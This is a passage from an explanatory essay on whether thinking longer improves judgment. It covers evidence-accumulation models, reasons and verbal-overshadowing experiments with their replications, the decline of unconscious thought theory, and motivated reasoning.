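Even where extra time clearly helps, people needn't have a separate corrective process. They might be doing the same thing for longer. Suppose that someone choosing between two answers keeps gathering pieces of evidence, such as memories or features of the problem, and each piece is a noisy hint. Let *v* (the "drift") be the average rate at which the evidence moves toward the right answer, and let *s* be the amount of noise. After a time *T*, the total has an average of *vT*. If the noise in one moment is independent of the noise in the next, its standard deviation is *s*√*T*. The person picks whichever answer the total favours, so

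P(correct) = Φ(*vT* / *s*√*T*) = Φ(*v*√*T* / *s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The signal grows in proportion to time and the noise only in proportion to its square root, which is why waiting helps.

| Time *T* | Evidence points the right way (*v*/*s* = 0.5) | Evidence points the wrong way (*v*/*s* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
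| 9 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The middle column shows diminishing returns. The first three extra units of time raise accuracy by 15 percentage points, and the next five add only 9. In the last column, more time makes errors more likely, because a person who judges Linda by her resemblance to a feminist will keep finding details that support the wrong answer. Their chance of being right by luck falls from 31% at *T* = 1 to almost zero at *T* = 9.

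If half the participants in an experiment have a drift of 0.5 and half have a drift of −0.5, the group will average exactly 50% at every value of *T*. A researcher would see no effect of time, even though half the group was improving and half was getting worse. This could in principle explain some of the flat results from experiments that slow people down, but the average would also be flat if time changed nothing.

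The formula assumes that the drift, *v*, is constant. But someone who remembers the conjunction rule while deliberating starts to gather a different kind of evidence, and *v* can change from negative to positive. This change is one way to represent an override in the default-interventionist model, though the accumulation model by itself doesn't explain why it happens.

### Why a few samples can be enough

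Similar reasoning applies when people estimate a quantity, such as the length of a river. Suppose that a person comes up with *k* estimates and averages them. Each estimate has the same bias, meaning that it is too high or too low by a certain amount on average, and a random error with a certain variance. If the random errors are independent, then

expected squared error = bias² + variance/*k*.

With a bias of 5 and a variance of 100, one estimate has an expected squared error of 25 + 100 = 125. Averaging four estimates reduces it to 25 + 25 = 50, and averaging 25 estimates reduces it to 25 + 4 = 29. Averaging can't reduce it below 25, because every estimate has the same bias.

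Independence is a strong assumption for estimates from one person, since the first number a person thinks of tends to influence the next. If the random errors have a correlation of 0.5, four estimates reduce the expected squared error only to 87.5, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to 75. Researchers have tried to make second guesses less dependent on first ones by asking people to consider why they might be wrong.

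*One and Done?* (2014) addresses the puzzle that human judgments often resemble the output of ideal Bayesian inference, yet people seem to base each decision on one or a few samples from the possibilities they consider, with likelier possibilities coming to mind more often. Each extra sample helps less than the one before, so it may be sensible to stop early. Vul and colleagues argue that when sampling takes time, making many quick and slightly worse decisions may be the best policy over a long period.

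To illustrate their argument, suppose the evidence makes option A 70% likely to be right and option B 30%. Someone who weighed all the evidence would choose A and be right 70% of the time. Someone who takes a single sample will choose A 70% of the time and be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Going with the majority of three samples raises this to 61%, and the majority of five raises it to 63%.

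Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and each sample takes 2 seconds. If each decision takes another 2 seconds to carry out, a person earns 2.4 points a minute with one sample per decision and only 1.7 with three, because making more decisions more than makes up for the extra errors. If each decision takes another 20 seconds instead, the extra samples add relatively little to the total time, and the person earns 0.54 points a minute with five samples per decision, compared with 0.44 with one.

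The argument therefore applies best to small decisions made in quick succession. Someone who buys only one house in their life has no next purchase to move on to, and a mistake would be expensive. The argument also depends on the samples being representative. Extra samples from a misleading memory would bring back the problem of negative drift.

Unrepresentative samples may also be useful. Extreme events are easier to remember than ordinary ones, such as one's 2,476th safe drive home, and affect decisions more strongly. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this might be a rational use of limited time and mental resources, although psychologists usually treat it as irrational.

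People's predictions about everyday quantities provide some evidence that individuals rely on small samples. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict, for example, how long a man would live, and found that the answers matched those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei point out that these answers were averages over many people. In their alternative model, each person uses a simple rule and has access only to a sample. Averaging over the group would hide much of the individual error, just as dividing the variance by *k* does in the formula above.

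### Better choices without a second kind of process

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether deliberation involves a different process from intuition. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) also recorded how long people took and how confident they were. Each of their 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past success rates were shown on the screen. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, while the others had to reflect and take their time.

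In one of the tasks, an expert with a success rate of 87% favoured stock A, two experts with success rates of 76% and 60% favoured stock B, and a fourth rated the stocks equally. Although more experts favoured B, A is the better choice if their errors are independent. The first expert's opinion multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13 = 6.7 in favour of A, while the two opinions favouring B together multiply them by only 0.76/0.24 × 0.60/0.40 = 4.8 in favour of B.

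People in the deliberate group took an average of 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 in the intuitive group, and made the better choice 91% of the time, compared with 87%. The researchers then checked which of several models best fitted each person's choices, times and confidence. Some models describe step-by-step strategies, such as counting supporters or calculating a weighted sum. Another, called parallel constraint satisfaction, treats the experts and stocks as a network. Support flows between each expert and the stock they favour, while the two stocks suppress each other, until the network settles. Because the network takes longer to settle when the experts disagree, the model predicts slow and uncertain choices in those cases, even with the same amount of information.

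The network model was the best fit for 59% of participants, and the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the two groups. Deliberate choices followed the model's predictions more closely than intuitive choices did. There was also weak evidence that deliberation brought people's weighting of good and bad experts closer to the ideal, but the effect was not significant after correction for the number of tests. On this account, deliberation improves choices by adjusting or double-checking a process that also runs in intuitive decisions.

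However, the study is too small to rule out a second process. The share of people who seemed to calculate a weighted sum was 24% in the intuitive group and 33% in the deliberate group, a difference in the direction a two-process theory predicts. Forst and Glöckner warn against concluding that intuition and deliberation are the same in general, since other tasks may require step-by-step work. No participants worked at their own pace, so the four-point advantage could be another case of rushing making judgment worse.

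## The view that analysing and verbalising can harm judgment

Psychologists who warn that deliberation can damage judgment make two claims. One is that people who list reasons for liking or disliking something end up with worse preferences. The other is that people who describe a face become worse at recognising it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In both cases, people put into words something they normally judge without words. The evidence for the second claim is much better, because researchers know which face in a line-up is the correct one and dozens of laboratories have repeated the main experiment. The experiments on preferences are small and old, and it's less clear what would count as a mistake in them.

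### Jams, courses and posters

The best-known experiments on listing reasons are by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler. In *Thinking too much* (1991), they compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than those who did not.

In a second study, 243 students evaluated college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute made their judgments more moderate, so that they distinguished less between the courses.

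The "expert opinion" on the courses came from student evaluations. Wilson accepted that a student in either study could disagree with the experts without making a mistake.

He and his colleagues therefore looked for a criterion that depended on the participants' own tastes. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), they showed five posters to 43 female students at the University of Virginia. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half the students, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their choice of degree and their career plans. Everyone then rated the posters.

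The experimenter said the study was over and offered each student a poster as a surprise gift. She left the room while the student chose, and the researchers worked out which poster each student had taken by counting the posters left in the bins. About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned the students and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it.

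| | Control group | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the Van Gogh and the Monet (1 to 9) | 6.6 and 7.5 | 5.5 and 6.6 |
| Ratings of the three humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9, 4.0 and 3.8 | 6.2, 5.4 and 4.8 |
| Students who took home a painting | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction (standard scores, where 0 is average) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Weeks later, students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the control group (p = 0.02). Before choosing, though, they had rated the poster they went on to take slightly higher than the control group had rated theirs. People also tend to talk themselves into liking what they have chosen, which would have made lower satisfaction less likely.

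### Why reasons might mislead

Wilson and colleagues think that people often can't tell why they like something, so they give whatever reasons are plausible and easy to state. A person might enjoy a Monet, for example, but when she tries to explain why, she may notice mainly that some colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. She then adopts the more negative attitude that her reasons imply.

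In terms of the weighted sum used earlier for apartments, giving reasons temporarily changes the weights. Suppose a student scores the Monet 9 for atmosphere and 3 for features that are easy to describe, and scores the cat poster 2 and 8. If she normally gives atmosphere a weight of 0.8 and describable features a weight of 0.2, the Monet totals 7.8 and the cat 3.2. If writing reasons changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the cat totals 6.2 and the Monet 4.8, so she takes the cat home. When she stops analysing it, she returns to her usual weights, and the poster is worth only 3.2 to her.

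The students' written reasons are consistent with this account. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 and 0.92 per poster), although the control group didn't much like those posters. For the paintings, the numbers were closer (1.59 and 1.20). The attitude implied by a student's reasons also correlated at 0.93 with her ratings. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because it would be just as high if people formed an opinion first and then wrote reasons to match. Random assignment to writing reasons changed the ratings, which is stronger evidence.

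People presumably often find reasons that fit what they already feel. Wilson and colleagues accept this, and expect attitudes to change mainly when the reasons that come to mind conflict with the first reaction, which is more likely when people know little about the subject. Someone who explains why she likes a can opener will probably name the features that matter to her. The steps of an arithmetic problem are also easy to put into words, which may be why giving written reasons did no harm in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment.

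Wilson and colleagues also say that paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't seem to disrupt attitudes in the same way, and that examining one's reasons could be useful when the first reaction is unwelcome, as with racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking. They concede that people in their experiments analysed their reasons only briefly and that longer analysis might do less harm. In another study by Wilson, though, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

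### Weak points in the evidence on reasons

The poster study was small, and one result doesn't fit the proposed mechanism well. If students became dissatisfied because writing reasons had made them choose the wrong poster, those who wrote reasons and still took a painting should have been as satisfied as the control group. But their average satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for control students who took a painting. Only six students who had written reasons and taken a humorous poster answered the phone, and they were the least satisfied, at −0.45. These groups are too small to show much, and students' own choices determined which group they were in. Some students may also have switched from one painting to the other. Still, the evidence that writing reasons lowered satisfaction is stronger than the evidence for the proposed explanation.

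The evidence that knowledge protects people from being misled by their own reasons is weaker still. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who wrote reasons rated the paintings 5.6 on average, compared with 7.4 in the control group. Among students who had taken more courses, the averages were 6.5 and 6.3, respectively. However, the effect of writing reasons did not differ significantly between the two groups of students (p = 0.10).

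Psychologists still teach the jam experiment as a classic, and Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel based a teaching video on it. Yet direct replications of the jam, course and poster experiments seem to be rare at best, and as of 2026 none of the three appears to have had a large preregistered one. Two of the three original experiments had fewer than 50 participants. Many well-known findings from samples that small have shrunk or disappeared on replication, so the claim that listing reasons makes preferences worse is plausible but poorly established.

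### Verbal overshadowing and its replication

Research on verbal overshadowing also began with a small experiment. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes of an unrelated task, half the participants spent five minutes describing the robber's face, and the other half listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to find the robber among eight photographs or said that he wasn't there. Of the 44 people who had described him, 17 picked him out (39%), compared with 28 of the 44 who had listed states and capitals (64%).

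The result is surprising because going over something usually helps people remember it. By 2014, other researchers had cited the paper more than 600 times, but the size of the effect was in doubt. A 2001 meta-analysis by Christian Meissner and John Brigham put it at about 12 points. Gregory Francis argued in 2012 that studies this small should have produced more null results than researchers had published, which is a sign of publication bias. Schooler himself had noticed the effect shrinking in later studies.

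In *Registered Replication Report: Schooler & Engstler-Schooler (1990)*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) measured the effect again in 31 laboratories. The laboratories preregistered their plans and used the original video and photographs, with Schooler's help. The control group listed countries and capitals instead of US states, because participants elsewhere might not know the states.

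The protocol contained a mistake that Schooler and the editors had missed. Participants described the robber straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes, whereas in the original experiment the 20-minute task came first. One of the laboratories noticed, and before anyone had analysed the results of the first round, the editors arranged a second with the original order. Twenty-two of the laboratories took part again.

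In the first round, where describers gave their description immediately, they were 4.0 percentage points less likely to pick out the robber (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). In the second, where describers waited 20 minutes to describe him and then saw the line-up immediately, they were 16.3 points less likely to pick him out (12.1 to 20.5). Describers did worse at all 22 laboratories in the second round, although the difference was three points or less at four of them. Results varied between laboratories no more than would be expected by chance.

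Rolf Zwaan, a psychologist whose laboratory took part in the first round, wrote in a blog post that he had expected the replication to fail. His laboratory found no significant effect, but its estimate of 5 points was close to the overall result. With 50 people per group, a single laboratory's estimate has a standard error of about √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or 10 points, so one laboratory has almost no chance of detecting a 4-point effect. No laboratory in the first round found a significant effect by itself, and anyone who had only counted significant results would have concluded that the effect wasn't real. The 31 laboratories together tested about 3,700 people, which was enough to detect it.

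The first round also resembled an experiment from the 1990 paper in which people described the robber at once and saw the line-up 10 minutes later. The deficit there was 22 points, with an interval from about 1 to 44. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, acknowledges that chance in small samples could explain why the effect shrank, though he still feels that something stranger is going on. Small samples and selective publication seem enough to explain the decline.

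The effect also appeared in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, which used a different video and culprit. Both age groups made fewer correct identifications after describing the culprit. Schooler has also reported that verbalising impairs memory for music and maps and the ability to solve insight problems, but says that these effects too became harder to obtain over time.

### Three explanations of verbal overshadowing

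Psychologists have three main explanations for why describing a face makes it harder to recognise:

- **Recoding:** People later remember their own description, which is cruder than their memory of the face and may contain mistakes.
- **A shift in processing:** Describing a nose and a chin gets people into the habit of examining one feature at a time. They carry this habit over to the line-up, although people recognise faces largely as wholes.
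- **A stricter criterion:** Describing the robber makes people more cautious about choosing anyone, so they more often say that he isn't there.

The timing results seem to favour the explanation that processing shifts, because a habit of looking at separate features could easily wear off during 20 minutes of crosswords. If a description had permanently replaced the memory of a face, the crosswords shouldn't bring the memory back.

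However, reversing the tasks changed two intervals at once. People in the second round saw the line-up sooner after describing the robber, but they also waited longer before describing him. Recoding could still be the explanation if people describe a face less accurately after 20 minutes and their mistakes then distort their memory. Alogna and colleagues say their results can't separate the effects of the two delays. To do that, an experiment would have to vary one delay while holding the other constant.

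*Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* provides some separate evidence against recoding, the idea that bad descriptions corrupt people's memories. If they did, those who wrote the worst descriptions should have made the most errors, but neither the amount nor the quality of what people wrote predicted whether they identified the right person.

The types of error help to test the third explanation. The table adds up the counts that Alogna and colleagues give for each laboratory.

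| Group | Picked the robber | Picked someone else | Said "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, described at once | 51% | 22% | 27% |
| First round, control | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Second round, described after 20 minutes | 38% | 25% | 37% |
| Second round, control | 54% | 25% | 21% |

In both rounds, describers were less willing to choose anyone. In the first round, they picked the robber less often, but also the wrong man less often. Among those who chose someone, 69% of describers and 68% of the control group were right. Extra caution could explain this result without any loss of memory.

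Greater caution can't easily explain the second round, where 61% of the describers who chose someone were right, compared with 69% in the control group. If describing had only made people more cautious, those who still chose someone should have been at least as accurate as those in the control group. So describing the robber probably also made it harder to tell him from the other men. An experiment from the 1990 paper supports this conclusion, since describers did worse even when they had to choose a face and couldn't say that the robber was missing.

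The computational study *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* states that the extra errors are typically wrong picks. In the replication, however, describers did not pick the wrong man more often in either round. The robber was in every line-up, so extra caution could only lower people's scores. If he were missing, "not present" would be the right answer and caution would help. Alogna and colleagues recommend using line-ups with and without the robber to find out how much of the effect comes from caution and how much from worse recognition.

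### Paintings and partial expertise

The Dutch psychologist Koen Dijkstra and his colleagues applied the idea of a shift in processing to judgments of art. In *Deliberation versus intuition: global versus local processing in judgment and choice* (2012), they argue that deliberation makes people concentrate on details at the expense of the whole. In their experiments, people judged the quality of modern paintings more accurately by intuition than after deliberate reasoning. To test this explanation, the researchers put people in either a detailed or a holistic frame of mind, which affected accuracy as predicted. A further study on poems gave similar results.

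If deliberation harms judgments of art because people can't explain what they see, the harm should depend on what they know. Dijkstra and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation versus intuition: decomposing the role of expertise in judgment and decision making* (2013). The paper divides expertise into experience with a subject and formal knowledge of it. They predicted that deliberation would hurt "intermediates", who have seen a lot of art but know little theory, because they may have good intuitions without the knowledge to understand them. Novices, by contrast, have no good intuitions to lose, and experts can explain theirs.

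In two experiments, as predicted, people with intermediate expertise judged art better by intuition than after deliberation, while the method made no difference for novices or experts. These studies have the same problem with their criterion as the jam experiment. Splitting people into three levels of expertise also leaves fewer in each group, so the pattern needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

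Dijkstra's finding may be compatible with the poster study, where writing reasons appeared to affect the least knowledgeable students most. Wilson and colleagues measured knowledge by counting art courses. A student who had taken none could still have seen hundreds of Monet reproductions and know which she enjoyed, and in Dijkstra's terms she would be an intermediate. The two studies also measured different outcomes. If a novice's first judgment was no better than a guess, deliberation can change her preference without making her judgment less accurate.

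## The view that distraction beats deliberation

Wilson's experiments suggested that people choose worse when they analyse their reasons. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) went much further in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, arguing that people do better on a complex choice, such as which house to buy, if they take in the facts, turn to something else for a while, and then choose. The BBC reported the idea under the headline "Sleep on it, decision-makers told". Larger experiments have since given the claim almost no support.

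### Unconscious thought theory

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren define conscious thought as thinking about a problem while paying attention to it, and unconscious thought as thinking about it while attention is elsewhere. Someone who can't decide between Florida and Tuscany for a holiday might drop the question and realise a day later that she wants Tuscany. According to their theory, she was thinking about it unconsciously in the meantime.

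Three of the theory's principles matter most for choices:

- **Capacity:** Consciousness can hold only about seven items at once, so a person who thinks hard about four flats with 12 features each will end up using only a few of the features. Unconscious thought has no such limit.
- **Weighting:** Unconscious thought naturally gives each feature about the right importance. Conscious thought gives too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words, much as Wilson proposed.
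- **Rules:** Only conscious thought can follow exact rules. Nobody can work out 13 × 14 by going on holiday, and unconscious thought treats rents of €595 and €605 as practically the same, even for someone with a limit of €600.

The theory therefore predicts that conscious thought is better for simple choices and unconscious thought for complex ones. To support the capacity principle, Dijksterhuis and Nordgren cite estimates that consciousness handles 10 to 60 bits of information per second, while the whole human system handles about 11.2 million. They warn against taking these numbers literally. Vision alone accounts for about 10 million of the 11.2 million bits, so that total doesn't measure the capacity available for comparing flats.

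In one of Dijksterhuis's first experiments, from 2004, 59% of distracted people picked the best of four flats, compared with 47% of those who thought about the choice and 36% of those who chose immediately. In the distracted group, 56% said they had judged the flats as a whole, compared with 27% of those who had thought about the choice, which fits the capacity principle. But these two groups had 30 people each, so the 12-point gap in how often they picked the best flat has a standard error of about 13 points and could easily be due to chance.

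### The 2006 car experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006), a paper in *Science*. Participants read about four imaginary cars. Some participants saw 4 attributes per car, and others saw 12. One car had 75% positive attributes, two had 50% and one had 25%. The researchers counted the car with the most positive attributes as the best, regardless of how important each attribute was. Half the participants then thought about the cars for four minutes. The other half spent the four minutes solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards.

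People who had thought about the cars usually picked the best one when there were 4 attributes, but did significantly worse when there were 12. With 12, they did no better than chance, which is 25% with four cars. The distracted people did about equally well in both cases. This interaction between complexity and type of thought was statistically significant (p < 0.04), but each of the four groups had only 18 to 22 people. A second experiment, in which even smaller groups rated the cars instead of choosing one, gave a similar result.

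The researchers also questioned shoppers as they left IKEA, where people mostly buy complex products such as furniture, and a department store that sells simpler things. A few weeks later, they phoned 27 customers of each shop. The IKEA customers who had thought more about their purchase were less satisfied with it, while the department store customers who had thought more were more satisfied. But these shoppers had decided how much to think, and someone who doesn't much like any sofa she can afford may deliberate for longer and end up less satisfied.

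### Early replications

Other laboratories soon tried to reproduce the unconscious thought advantage. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker (2008) used the same car descriptions but asked participants to rate the cars, and added a group who did so immediately. Waroquier and colleagues ran a loose replication, an exact one, and a third that corrected flaws in the original method, such as confusing instructions. They found no benefit from distraction and some evidence that deliberation was better.

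Calvillo and Penaloza (2009), in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, avoided the problem of weighting the attributes by making one car at least as good as the others on every attribute and better on some, so it was the best choice whatever a person cared about. With 12 attributes, 18 of 20 people chose this car after thinking and 16 of 20 after distraction. These scores left little room for improvement, so the researchers made the task harder in later experiments. The table shows the gap between people's ratings of the best and worst options, on a 10-point scale, in Acker's study and in these later experiments. A larger gap means a better judgment.

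| Participants and task | Rated immediately | After thinking | After distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 Australians, 5 seconds per attribute | 1.97 | 2.58 | 1.24 |
| 60 Californians, 2 seconds per attribute | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| 60 Californians, all attributes shown together | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 38 Californians, no option best on every attribute | 1.79 | Not tested | 0.68 |

The distracted group did worst all four times, although none of the differences between groups was conclusive. Calvillo and Penaloza estimated that their experiments had at most a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as those Dijksterhuis reported in 2004, so each null result means little by itself. But it is harder to explain why all four results went in the wrong direction if distraction helps.

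In 2011, Strick, Dijksterhuis and other defenders of the theory responded to these failures with a meta-analysis of published and unpublished studies, which found an average advantage for distraction of about 0.22 standard deviations. The advantage was larger when, for example, participants saw pictures of the options or did word-search puzzles instead of anagrams. The failed replications may not have met the right conditions. However, the 2006 car experiment itself used anagrams, which the meta-analysis associated with the smallest effects.

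Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, designed a task that met all the recommended conditions. Each of the 48 students made one choice after thinking and another after doing a puzzle, and distraction brought no significant benefit. The researchers then tried inducing mental fatigue and making the choices more complex. The only significant difference was an advantage for deliberation when the choices were more complex, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

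They also reviewed 55 published experiments, of which 25 favoured distraction, 4 favoured deliberation and 26 showed no significant difference. In all but one of the experiments that favoured distraction, people who had thought about their choice did no better than chance. This is odd, because someone who has just read that a car has nine good features out of 12 should remember something useful, and in many other experiments people did. Some of the apparent advantage of distraction may come from groups of deliberators who happened to do unusually badly.

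### The large replication of 2015

All these experiments were small. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) repeated the earlier test with 399 psychology students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had run his original studies. They used his descriptions of cars and apartments and again met the recommended conditions. The best option had nine desirable features out of 12, two others had six, and the worst had three. The students saw each feature for 2.5 seconds.

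Each student made one choice after three minutes of word-search puzzles and another after thinking. Half the students had to think for exactly three minutes, and the others could think for as long as they liked. The students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% of the time after the puzzles (p = 0.30). For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% after thinking and 55.2% after the puzzles.

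The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis was that distraction has no effect. The other was based on six experiments by defenders of the theory, in which 62% of distracted people and 31% of deliberators chose the best option. The new data were 7.83 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89% confident that distraction has no effect (7.83/8.83).

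A smaller predicted effect would have given a smaller Bayes factor, though. The difference of 3.7 points between the two conditions also has a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction, if a student's two choices are independent. So the experiment is strong evidence against an advantage of 31 points, but it can't rule out an advantage of a few points. An advantage that small would hardly justify telling people to stop thinking about important decisions.

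### Small studies and missing results

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results, including their own, in a meta-analysis. Of these, 45 showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.26.

To check whether publication bias had inflated this average, the researchers drew a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Without such bias, imprecise studies should scatter about equally on both sides of the true effect. All the significant results in favour of distraction came from small, less precise studies, and few studies of that size found equally large effects in the other direction. The asymmetry was statistically significant (p = 0.04). A standard correction, which added ten hypothetical studies to make the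 plot symmetrical, reduced the average to 0.018 (−0.10 to 0.14).

The correction is only a guess about what is missing, and asymmetry can have other causes. But selective publication is a plausible explanation, because an experiment in which a word puzzle improves people's choices is more newsworthy than one in which it worsens them, and a journal may reject a small study for its size when it contradicts a famous result. Nieuwenstein and colleagues concluded that there was no reliable support for an advantage for distraction.

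*Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline*, a 2022 blog post from Replication Index, also suggests selective reporting. It analysed 534 test results from 44 articles on the subject and found that 64% were statistically significant, although the strength of the evidence suggested that only about 30% should have been. The software that collected the results could not distinguish tests of the theory from incidental ones, so the analysis is better evidence about the literature as a whole than about any one finding. The number of new articles had been falling slowly since 2011, but citations were still rising.

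### Dijksterhuis's reply

Dijksterhuis accepted that psychologists had sometimes analysed their data poorly, but he rejected the meta-analysis. He told Scientific American, in *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart after All*, that it would have reached a different conclusion if it had included all previous experiments, and that evidence for the effect was growing quickly.

The excluded experiments don't seem to help his case much. Nieuwenstein and colleagues started with 81 comparisons of choices between options with many features, and left out 12. One had too little reported data. In seven, the experimenters had told participants to memorise the information instead of forming an impression, and the other four involved simple choices with only 16 attributes in total. The theory predicts little or no advantage for distraction in simple choices, and its defenders had found that the instructions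 matter. According to Scientific American, researchers had claimed an advantage for distraction in only one of the excluded experiments.

Dijksterhuis's argument would be stronger if he meant the 48 other comparisons the researchers found, on outcomes such as creativity, moral judgment and later satisfaction with a purchase. The meta-analysis can't show whether distraction helps with those. But adding them would mix quite different outcomes and wouldn't change the result of the experiment with 399 students.

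### Medical decisions

Some researchers had already recommended unconscious thought to doctors. In 2010, de Vries and colleagues, including Dijksterhuis, reported that clinical psychology students diagnosed two complex cases more accurately after four minutes of word puzzles than after four minutes of conscious thought. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined this study with the three others they could find on medical decisions. The average advantage for distraction was not statistically significant (0.14 standard deviations, interval −0.16 to 0.43).

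The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, and the studies disagreed more than chance would explain. Dijksterhuis had suggested that experts gain most from unconscious thought, but in these studies distraction looked somewhat better for novices than for experts. Vadillo and colleagues concluded that it would be premature to advise clinicians to rely on distraction, but deliberation didn't consistently improve clinicians' decisions either.

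### First impressions

In most of these experiments, distraction and deliberation led to about equally good choices, so the failure of unconscious thought theory doesn't mean that four minutes of conscious thought improve a choice. The choices were probably similar because people had already made up their minds while reading. In the 2015 replication, students who could think for as long as they liked took an average of 23 seconds. In one of the medical studies, family doctors who could take their time used a median of 7 seconds after reading a case.

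If people form an opinion as they read, those who choose immediately should do about as well as the others. The results in the table above generally fit this, and the immediate group was the only one in Calvillo and Penaloza's experiments that consistently told the best option from the worst. *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making?* (Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet, 2009) also included an immediate group and found no advantage for distraction. But these groups were small, and immediate choosers did worst in Dijksterhuis's 2004 experiment. A quick impression may well be as good as four minutes of thought, but researchers have tested this less thoroughly than they have tested whether distraction helps.

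These quick choices also followed a minute and a half or more of reading, so they weren't snap judgments. Participants usually had to deliberate from memory because the list of features was gone before they started. Someone buying a real car can reread the specifications, make notes and look up whatever is missing. Four minutes of thought could be much more useful under those conditions.

### Breaks and creative problems

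People stuck on a puzzle sometimes solve it after a break, which psychologists call incubation. Acker left studies of incubation out of his meta-analysis because solving a problem is a different task from choosing between options. The failed replications with cars and apartments are therefore not evidence against incubation. Calvillo and Penaloza, who found no benefit from distraction in their experiments, accept that breaks sometimes help people solve problems or recall a word on the tip of the tongue.

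Dijksterhuis and Nordgren think that the unconscious keeps working on the problem during the break. But they acknowledge that other researchers usually give a simpler explanation, that a break helps people forget a wrong approach. A chess player who keeps analysing the same bad line may see a better move when she comes back to the board. If this is right, breaks should mainly help people who started with a wrong approach, and Vul and Pashler reported in 2007 that a break helped only people whom they had first misled. Someone comparing four flats isn't usually stuck in this way, so a break could help with a puzzle without helping anyone choose a flat.

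## The view that reasoning mostly justifies what people already think

In the experiments with cars and flats, many participants seem to have made up their minds while still reading. According to three theories, this is common, and deliberation often only supplies reasons for a conclusion people already have or want. The theories differ about what biases reasoning, and therefore about how thinking longer alone should affect judgment.

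### Wanting a conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. She argues that people can't believe something just because they want to. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But the conclusion they want biases their search of memory. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures and form a theory about why people with her personality do well. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she could also use what she knows to argue the opposite.

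Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, describe experiments by Peter Ditto and his colleagues that fit this account. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper as part of a fake test for an unhealthy enzyme deficiency. In one version, the experimenters told them how often the test gave false positives. When the false-positive rate was high, people with bad news used it to dismiss the test, while people with good news gave the rate little weight. If wishes affected beliefs directly, people with bad news could have ignored the result, but they looked for reasons to doubt it.

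In another experiment, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested whether self-serving judgment depends on deliberation. They let participants assign themselves either a short, fun task or a long, hard one, knowing that someone else would get the other. Participants could also leave the decision to a computer. People who took the easy task rated their behaviour as fairer than did people who were left with the hard one. When participants made these ratings under a mental load, the gap disappeared. Deliberation seems to have made people less consistent here, probably by giving them a chance to find excuses.

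According to Kunda, people who want to be accurate usually think more carefully, but they have to want it early enough. In a simulated murder trial, Philip Tetlock found that the order of the evidence influenced people less if they expected to justify their verdict to others. Telling them they would have to justify it after they had already seen the evidence made no difference. Careful thought can also make judgment worse when people don't know a better way to reason. In a later experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions thought in more complex ways, but irrelevant information affected them more.

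### Reaching a verdict first

Kunda argues that biased reasoning helps to produce a belief, but Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that moral reasoning usually comes after the verdict. In his model, a moral verdict appears suddenly, along with a feeling of approval or disapproval. People start to reason when they need to justify it, like a lawyer building a case.

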